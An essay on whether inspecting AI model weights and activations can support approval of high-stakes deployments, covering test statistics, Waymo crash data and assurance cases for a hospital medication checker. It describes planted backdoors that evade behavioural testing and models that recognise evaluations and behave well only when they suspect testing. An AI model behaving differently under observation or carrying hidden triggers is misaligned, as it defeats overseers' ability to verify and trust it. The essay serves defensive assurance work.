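# Model inspection as evidence for deploying high-stakes AI systems

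## The deployment decision and what it means to inspect a model

Model inspection means examining the numbers inside a trained AI model, its weights or internal activations. The usual alternative, behavioural testing, judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Regulators, hospitals, armed forces and AI developers have an interest in both because they must decide whether to deploy a model where its errors can kill, injure or do large-scale damage. They cannot rely on the builders to explain how the model reaches its answers. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

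### What the decision maker has to decide

The body in charge can approve, approve with limits, or refuse a stated use of a stated model version. For example, a hospital considering a neural network for reading chest X-rays can ask whether version 2.3 may flag suspected collapsed lungs in adults, on images from its own two scanners, with a radiologist reading every image the same day. Whether the network is "good" is too vague a question to answer. The details in the hospital's question are operating conditions: the inputs, users, environment and permissions for which an approval holds. Using the same network to read children's images at night with nobody checking would be a different deployment, even if the network itself is unchanged.

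*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, treats the deployment decision as one about a configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. A language model with an excellent test score may still have access to a tool that moves money, with an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The method allows five outcomes (deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate, stop). It records the test result, the assessment of what that result supports, and the decision separately, so that a pass is not mistaken for an approval. It also records the configuration that produced each piece of evidence and a date for reviewing it. A major model update may then invalidate a test of the model's answers without affecting the evidence for a refund limit that a separate server enforces.

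The scheme is a specification that nobody has yet validated in practice, as Srivastava acknowledges. Its treatment of versions is still sound, and it applies especially to inspection, because inspecting one version's weights gives evidence about those weights, and retraining replaces them.

### Why an accuracy score does not settle it

Decision makers most often see a benchmark score, which is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions or cases. Because the score is an average, it treats all errors alike. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" scores 99% and misses every tumour. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework, therefore calls for false-positive and false-negative rates, and for separate results on different segments of the data where these matter.

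An average can also hide different kinds of unreliability. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the institute's work on benchmark statistics, describes two tasks on which a set of language models scored roughly 83% on average. One consisted of word problems about small tables, the other of judging whether logical arguments were valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, while on the logic problems the models were more likely to answer the same question differently on different attempts. This difference matters to whoever sets limits on a model's use. If failures cluster on recognisable questions, they can exclude those questions from the permitted use, but such exclusions don't help when the model's answer to the same question is right on some attempts and wrong on others.

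The evidence also depends on the choice of inputs. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is harder to estimate because the set is only a sample, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Even generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and a system used in a hospital ward or at a road junction may face different ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, includes a separate requirement for evidence that a score supports claims about behaviour in deployment. A benchmark can produce the same score on every run and still leave out much of the ability it is meant to measure.

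A test set can miss rare behaviour because it is too small. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of containing it. Hidden behaviour is even harder to find. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in an image. If testers do not know the trigger, the model may score as well as a sound one however many ordinary cases they add. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators choose them by rules of thumb. Testers have stronger tools than benchmarks, including field trials and deliberate attacks, but these also rely on the model's outputs.

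### What a neural network contains

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of several numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −0.25. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. If the inputs are 0.5 and 6, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. The weights are the same in both cases. The outputs, 0.5 and 0, are activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally while processing one input.

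Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A layer turns a list of numbers *x* into *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and *f* is a simple rule. Training sets both *W* and *b*. In an image network, the first layers may respond to edges and the later ones to whole objects. A language model converts fragments of text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment.

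During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. No engineer writes a rule such as "if there is a shadow here, report a tumour". Whatever rule the network follows is spread across its weights, and anyone with a copy of them can recompute the activations for any input.

Reading a rule back out of the weights is harder. Sharkey and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so an analyst cannot simply assign a meaning to each one. Even complete access may still leave the analyst without an explanation, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the standard methods of neuroscience to study the chip from an early home video-game console while it ran three games. The chip had 3,510 transistors, and they could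 simulate every connection and state. In one of their tests, they disabled transistors one at a time, and some removals stopped one game but not the others. These were not "Donkey Kong transistors", because they carried out elementary operations, such as addition, which one game happened to need at that point. The methods found real structure in the data but did not produce the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn.

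Jonas and Kording tested the tools of neuroscience, and other tools may work better on neural networks. They also thought they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip perform one function at a time. Their example still applies to any inspection finding of the form "remove this part and that behaviour stops", because the label given to the part can be wrong even when the measurement is correct.

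### What access allows

How much an evaluator can examine depends on the access the model's owner grants. Casper and colleagues sort this access into levels, using terms from software testing. A gradient, listed in the table, measures how much a result would change if one input or one weight changed slightly.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, attacks written by hand |
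| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, freedom to retrain | Study of internal mechanisms, attacks computed from gradients, retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own findings | Checks on data and method, better-aimed tests |

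Model inspection needs white-box access, or at least extensive grey-box access. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that outsiders often cannot obtain the weights of the powerful commercial models that cause most concern. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which an outside evaluator may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

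There is also a good case for black-box access, the most basic level. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, argues that every audit should have at least this access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and show how it would behave in practice. This is right for the inputs tried, provided the model behaves the same way under test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it behave differently.

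Some methods combine the two approaches. For example, an attack can use gradients, which require access to the model's internals, to find a dangerous input. A second evaluator can then reproduce the resulting output without that access.

### Four kinds of inspection

Four kinds of inspection are relevant to approval. Each could support a different claim, meaning a statement that can be true or false and needs evidence.

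A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so a program can sometimes prove things about it without trying inputs one by one. For example, if the first input of the neuron described above lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 4, the neuron's total must lie between −1 and 2, so it can pass on at most 2. Proof over a range of inputs extends this calculation to whole networks, and could support the claim that no input in a defined range makes the model break a stated rule.

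The best-known way to explain a single output is the saliency map, a picture of which parts of the input most affected that output. Some methods compute the map from gradients. Others hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, which strictly speaking doesn't require looking inside the model. Explanations of this kind can support the claim that a particular output depended on relevant parts of the input, such as the lung in an X-ray rather than the lettering on the film.

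Analysts searching for planted triggers start with the model and try to find an input that nobody has yet seen. They may look for a small pattern that would force the same output whatever else the input contained, or for internal signs that distinguish a tampered model from a sound one. A clean result could support the claim that the model has no backdoor of the kinds the search can find.

Reading internal activations is the kind of inspection most closely associated with language models. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to do it. An analyst can start with a concept and look for it, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property, such as deception, from activations. Or the analyst can first break the activations into parts and then ask what each part does. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many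 components, with few active at once and each ideally having one meaning. Either method could support the claim that signs of a property were present, or absent, inside the model while it processed particular inputs. The claim covers only signs of the property because a probe detects a correlation, and the model may not use what the probe picks up.

All four claims are much narrower than "this system is acceptable for this use". An assurance case connects them to that conclusion through a structured argument backed by evidence.

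### Explanation, prediction and acceptability

Debates about inspection often conflate how a model works, how it will behave in use, and whether that use is acceptable. Sharkey and colleagues mention an example that shows the difference. Some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. This finding about how the models work suggests a prediction about their behavior, that they will do worse on fish in open water. Whether anyone should use such a model also depends on the task, since the same model may be adequate for sorting anglers' snapshots but useless for counting fish stocks with underwater cameras.

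Even the question "how does it work?" can ask for several things. NIST separates what happened in a system, how it reached a decision, and why, in terms that mean something to the user. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, distinguishes explaining the whole model from explaining one decision, and explaining a past accident from predicting the next one. An explanation that satisfies a developer may be of no use to a doctor, and an investigator wants to know why one decision went wrong, while an approving body wants a forecast.

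Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This standard is demanding, and it is useful to decision makers because they can check whether an explanation meets it. An explanation of the fish model that gives no idea where the model will fail does not meet the standard.

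Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, insist most strongly on the distinction between explanation and acceptability. They argue that knowledge of a model's mechanisms is relevant to the deployment decision but should not settle it. They point out that societies license surgeons without any theory of the surgeon's brain, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw the licence. All of these safeguards may be missing for a well-understood model, and it may be easy to check an opaque model's answers independently. They therefore propose approving a model for a specific use in a specific domain, with inspection considered alongside behavioural evaluation, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people.

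The comparison is weak in one respect. Examiners have long experience of how people fail, and a candidate who can remove an appendix is unlikely to have been relying on a spurious cue like the angler's fingers. A neural network might be, and tests that share the quirks of its training data will not expose it. Konrad and colleagues themselves grant that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive internal objectives, and Orgad and colleagues doubt that an auditor could rule out backdoors from outputs alone. The disagreement is thus about how often inspection reveals something about future behaviour that tests would have missed, which can be settled by measuring it for each method.

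Deciding whether a system's risks are acceptable requires a different kind of judgement. *Manage*, part of NIST's guidance on AI risks, describes a formal process in which an organisation weighs a system's risks against its benefits, considers alternatives that don't use AI, and records the risk that remains. Missing one collapsed lung in a thousand may be tolerable if a radiologist reads every image anyway, but intolerable if the network makes the final decision. Inspecting the weights can't determine which risks a hospital should accept, but it can change the forecast that the hospital uses in weighing them. Orgad and colleagues propose judging such research by whether it leads people to make different decisions, and the hospital can apply the same standard. A finding that the network relies on the lettering on the film should be enough to change an approval into a refusal, or at least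 into a much narrower permission.

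## What testing alone can show

A test that produces no failures puts a limit on how often a system can fail, and the limit depends on the number of trials. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of inputs. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

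(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but *n* clean tests cannot establish that. One failure among the *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Ten thousand tests without a failure give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need three million tests without a failure, and a reliable way to tell whether each answer was right.

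The same reasoning applies to a system that runs continuously. If it fails at a rate of λ per hour, it runs for *T* hours without failing with probability e^(−λ*T*), and the 95% upper confidence limit on λ after *T* failure-free hours is about 3/*T*. Showing at that confidence level that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years.

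Aviation uses a target of this size. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The requirement formally excluded software faults. They did not think the figure unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

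### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, but even with 10,000, the average wait would be 114 years.

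Butler and Finelli then examined ways around this wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, they found that exposing the last bug they needed to remove would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers find the frequent faults early and are left hunting for the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

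Adding redundant programs does not reduce the testing needed, because the programs can fail on the same inputs. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so a developer has to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. The same difficulty arises when a developer uses one AI model to check another, since models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs.

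This part of the argument is also relevant to inspection. Butler and Finelli were no longer treating the system as a black box, since they knew how its parts fitted together, but its overall reliability still depended on a number that only testing could supply.

Faster testing helps in some cases, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. In Butler and Finelli's example, a controller that handles ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, but a system that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. A hospital network that reads a few hundred scans a day is closer to the second case, but its testing is limited by the shortage of scans with a trustworthy diagnosis.

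Littlewood and Strigini found the same limit by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, they should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for a billion more hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure. Anyone who wants to claim a million hours after testing for 1,000 must have been nearly convinced of the system's reliability before the test began.

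Such prior confidence needs a scientific basis, and Littlewood and Strigini found the available ones weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed in the next with a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. This is useful, but the remaining 1/12 chance of failure is far greater than one in a billion. They thought combining several kinds of evidence would help, though not dramatically.

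### What millions of miles can establish

Road safety has a less extreme target, and cars accumulate experience quickly. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a developer's cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would still need about 12.5 years to cover it.

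That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

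A decade later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached the 275 million miles by carrying passengers, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares how many crashes its cars have had with how many would be expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate counts derived from Waymo's published figures. The 95% ranges are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

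| Crash outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. However, Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold.

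The comparison depends on how the human crash rate is estimated. Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the count of injury crashes to allow for the roughly 32% that go unreported. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result with a different method. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

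Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison with Waymo may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's figures give some reason to doubt this. Such braking mainly prevents rear-end collisions, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 48% for those and 96% at intersections, although the rear-end figure also includes crashes in which another car ran into a Waymo. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for the newest human-driven cars. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that summary figures can serve as publicity and obscure unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

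Nobody had to read the network's weights to gather this evidence, and for injuries in these cities it is stronger than anything an analyst could now infer from the weights. But it became available only after release. Waymo calls the crash record a retrospective check and relies on a safety case, prepared before release, to argue that a given version is safe enough. Its researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the car that started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the car that had to respond.

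A robotaxi company can start with a few cars and add more as its safety record grows, because each crash harms a limited number of people. Developers can't learn gradually in this way with a system whose first serious failure could kill thousands.

### When the assumptions fail

The 3/*n* limit assumes independent trials, test inputs like those in deployment, and a model that stays the same. Any of these assumptions can fail without making the test report look worse.

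Suppose the 10,000 clean tests consist of 100 basic questions, each reworded 100 times. If the model fails on a question in every wording or in none, the testers have run only 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%, which raises the possible failures per day from 300 to 30,000. Failures in use can also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If one car misreads an unfamiliar road sign, the whole fleet may misread it on the same morning.

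Test inputs must also occur in roughly the proportions found in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Waymo's record, for example, covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so its results in Phoenix are weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. Results differ even among the cities covered: IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

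An attacker who planted a backdoor violates this assumption, because they can use its trigger every time. The 3/*n* limit still holds for ordinary users, but it doesn't apply to the attacker the hospital or army is worried about.

The most common of these problems is that the model changes. Strictly, every update resets *n* to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failure. Waymo pools the miles from its successive software releases because splitting them would leave too little data on each. Waymo's total grew by 50 million miles between its last two reports, according to Infobae. At that pace, a single unchanged version would need more than five reporting periods to drive 275 million miles.

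Pooling data across versions is reasonable when each version resembles the last and the developer checks every new one by other means. It is harder to defend for language models, because developers may replace one model with another trained from scratch, which has new abilities and perhaps new faults.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which ordinary software cannot do unless someone programs it to. The model may pick up on details such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. This ability, called evaluation awareness, undermines the second assumption even when the testers have chosen realistic tasks, because test and use can still differ in how the model interprets the situation.

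A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise, so a high rate of suspicion does not show how often the model misbehaves or pretends. A high rate could still greatly reduce the evidence that testing provides.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them and, in the worst case, that this suspicion always makes it behave well. Then only the other 400 tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The upper limit on its failure rate in such situations is 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times the limit that the full 10,000 tests appeared to justify. At a million uses a day, that limit would allow 7,500 failures a day.

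The size of the problem depends on how often the model also suspects a test in real use. If it suspected one just as often there, and behaved well as a result, the tests would be representative, but few decision makers would want safety to depend on a model's mistaken belief that it is being watched. They need to know how its behaviour changes when it does not suspect a test, and a count of passes does not show that.

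Testers can build their tests from real tasks, or developers can try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, which requires inspection. Another response is to monitor the model after release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, considers monitoring models in use and investigating incidents alongside audits before deployment. Monitoring covers real situations, but it detects failures only after they have happened.

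### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a model can answer two queries safely even if one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dangerous answer and the other had a one-in-a-trillion chance. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance for each query and called it the elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output.

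Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. If they rescale each probability *p* to −ln(−ln *p*) and plot the largest values against the logarithm of the number of queries, the points fall close to a straight line. They extend this line to forecast the largest elicitation probability in a set far larger than any they have tested.

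Suppose the worst of every 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-billion (10^−9) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of every 1,000 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, or to two-thirds of its size. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of 10^−4, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 460, and the worst of a million about 1 in 60. An ordinary test of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

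The forecasts worked for very different behaviours, including power-seeking actions and help with making dangerous chemicals, over up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had used to make them. They improve on the 3/*n* limit, under which a near miss counts the same as a perfectly safe answer. They are probably the better guide to accidental failures for a developer about to go from thousands of test queries to millions of users.

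The forecasts still depend on future queries coming from the same population as the tested ones, and on the worst failures following the same pattern as the near misses. A well-made backdoor breaks that pattern, because queries without the trigger may show no raised probability of failure, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Evaluation awareness could also lower the measured probabilities across the test set, making the forecast too optimistic.

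### The gap that inspection would have to fill

Decision makers therefore need evidence, before release and again after each update, about untested inputs that may not resemble the tested ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, inspection would have to justify some of the confidence that an observer has before the test. In the simplest form of their formula, prior confidence counts as extra hours of failure-free running. To support an even chance of another billion hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, an inspection would have to be equivalent to almost a billion failure-free hours. Only formal proof aims at that kind of certainty, and Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof can contain errors and applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

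Inspection can be useful at a much lower standard when the doubt is specific. Suppose a defence ministry puts the chance that a supplier's model contains a backdoor at 1%. If the model passes ten thousand tests that don't include the trigger, the chance remains about 1%. If a search of the weights that detects nine in ten such backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The size of the reduction depends on the method's detection rate, which is the share of faulty models it flags. The ministry therefore needs to know that rate for backdoors an enemy would plant, not only for those researchers found convenient to study.

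## How an assurance case is built and where inspection enters it

Airliners fly although nobody has tested their software for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that engineers start the tests with good reasons to believe the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident that it has none, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely, whereas without that prior confidence there would be only an even chance of another *n*. Regulators also don't need to be sure about a fleet's whole lifetime at the start. They can approve the first few aircraft for the first few months and then count the hours those aircraft fly, so about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

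An assurance case sets out the reasons for developers' initial confidence so that other people can check them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted them.

### From the top claim to the evidence

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to check medication orders. A doctor types an order, and the model reads it together with the patient's age, weight, allergies, kidney function and other medicines. It clears the order or flags it as questionable. Two pharmacists currently check every order. Under the plan, only one would, with the model's verdict on the screen.

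The hospital begins with a top claim that using version 4.1 of the checker causes no more serious medication harm than the present check by two pharmacists. It then adds the operating conditions, without which nobody could test the claim. The checker reads orders for adults on the general wards, typed in English into the hospital's own system. It can query an order but cannot change one, and it does not handle chemotherapy or intensive care.

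No single piece of evidence could support a claim this broad, so the hospital splits it into sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What inspection could add |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy in scope:** the checker misses at most 2% of dangerous orders on these wards | Tests on past orders, then a trial in which it runs silently beside the pharmacists | Some support: signs of whether it relies on dose and kidney function or on a spurious cue |
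| **No hidden trigger:** no planted phrase or pattern makes it clear a dangerous order | Records of who could alter the model or its training data, deliberate attacks | Strong support, if the search works: a search of weights and activations |
| **Safe failure:** if the checker crashes, stalls or receives an order outside its scope, two pharmacists check the order | Tests of the surrounding software, staffing plans | Little: perhaps whether its activations look different on unfamiliar orders |
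| **Human review works:** the pharmacist still catches dangerous orders that the checker clears | Trials with planted errors, repeated over months | None |
| **Drift is noticed:** staff detect a fall in performance within a week and withdraw the checker | Monitoring records, rehearsals | Little: activations may reveal new kinds of order, but not whether anyone acts |

Model inspection cannot test the sub-claim about human review because the weakness is in the pharmacist's behavior. A pharmacist who has seen the checker be right for six months may stop reading the orders closely, and the hospital can find that out only by watching pharmacists work.

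The hospital also needs an inference rule, a reason why the five sub-claims together establish the top claim. Here the rule is that they cover every way the checker could add to the harm. This rule fails because nothing in the table limits false alarms, and if the checker queries too many sound orders, urgent antibiotics will reach patients late. The hospital has to add a limit on false alarms to the accuracy sub-claim before the argument holds.

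The evidence is at the bottom of the structure. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as objective, repeatable information recorded while people build and use the system. A log of test results is evidence in this sense. The explanation of why those results show that the checker is accurate is part of the argument, and it can be wrong even if every entry in the log is correct.

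A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of this structure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a ward trial in which the checker misses 6% of dangerous orders. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the hospital learns that some test orders were also in the checker's training data, the test no longer shows that the checker is accurate, although it may still be accurate.

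While a defeater remains unresolved, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the claim it affects as unsupported, along with the claims that rest on it. The hospital can refute the defeater, change the checker or the argument, or accept what is left as a residual doubt. To accept it, the hospital must judge how likely the doubt is to matter and how bad the worst result would be. It must also consider how many such doubts it has accepted, since ten minor ones may be tolerable when a hundred are not.

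### Two notations and a method for machine learning

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree that runs from the top claim down to the evidence. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals", the ways of splitting them are "strategies", and items of evidence are "solutions". Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. The hospital's top claim would be a goal, its operating conditions would be context, and the report of the ward trial would be a solution. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

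The other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has a symbol for each. An argument symbol sits between a claim and whatever supports it, and there the author must explain why the support is sufficient. Writing that explanation matters more than the choice of notation.

Neither notation tells a developer what to argue. For machine-learned components, the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) does. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages, which would run roughly as follows for the medication checker:

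1. **Scoping.** Define the checker's role beside the pharmacist and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. **Requirements.** Turn "no more serious harm" into something measurable for the model, such as missing at most 2% of dangerous orders.
3. **Data.** Show that the training and test orders represent these wards, including rarely used drugs.
4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of model and the way of training it.
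5. **Verification.** Check that the model meets its requirements on orders it has never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Check that it still meets them once it is connected to the hospital's systems.

The developers do this work while building the component, and a result at one stage can send them back to another. If verification shows that the checker fails on patients with kidney disease, they may need more such patients in the training data. Each stage has a pattern for the matching part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, counts 34 items of evidence in total.

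AMLAS ties every claim to the wider system, because a component can be accurate and still dangerous. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway that reads a road sign correctly but misjudges where it is. If the sign applies only to traffic leaving at the next exit, the car may brake hard on the main carriageway.

Inspection fits most naturally into the learning and verification stages, and it doesn't help with scoping or most of the deployment work. Paterson and colleagues designed the assurance method mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not for large language models. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model would probably be unable to complete the data stage, since it can rarely see what the supplier trained the model on.

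### The stricter standard of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires stricter reasoning. If the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well, not just likely, because a gap in the reasoning may hide a safety flaw. The case's writers close any gap with a side-claim, such as "these five sub-claims cover every way in which the checker could add to the harm", and must support that too. The finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that its writers have dealt with doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

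To make cases easier to check, the method allows only five kinds of step. An author may split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, derive a value from other values, or replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as moving from the tested model to the copy the hospital installed. The fifth kind of step brings in evidence.

Evidence supports a claim about what somebody measured before it supports a claim that is useful to the case. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a Second World War example. The US Army Air Force counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselages of returning aircraft and 1.11 on the engines. Armouring the fuselage on this evidence would have been a mistake, because the count left out aircraft that had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were fewer holes, since aircraft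 hit there were less likely to return. The hospital could make the same mistake by testing its checker on the errors in the pharmacy's log, which contains only errors that somebody caught.

With inspection, the gap between the evidence and the claim it must support is wide. A specialist may report that a certain search found no trigger in version 4.1, but the hospital needs to show that version 4.1 has no trigger. To infer this from the search result, it needs a tested theory of which triggers the search can find and how often it finds them.

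Bloomfield and Rushby, who had traditional software such as flight control in mind, hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its builders have dealt with them. The hospital could reach that standard for the software that routes orders around a crashed checker, but not for the language model, because inspection so far explains only fragments of it. The hospital can still make the top claim depend less on the model, for example by keeping the second pharmacist for the most dangerous drugs.

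### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. If they are independent, its confidence that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

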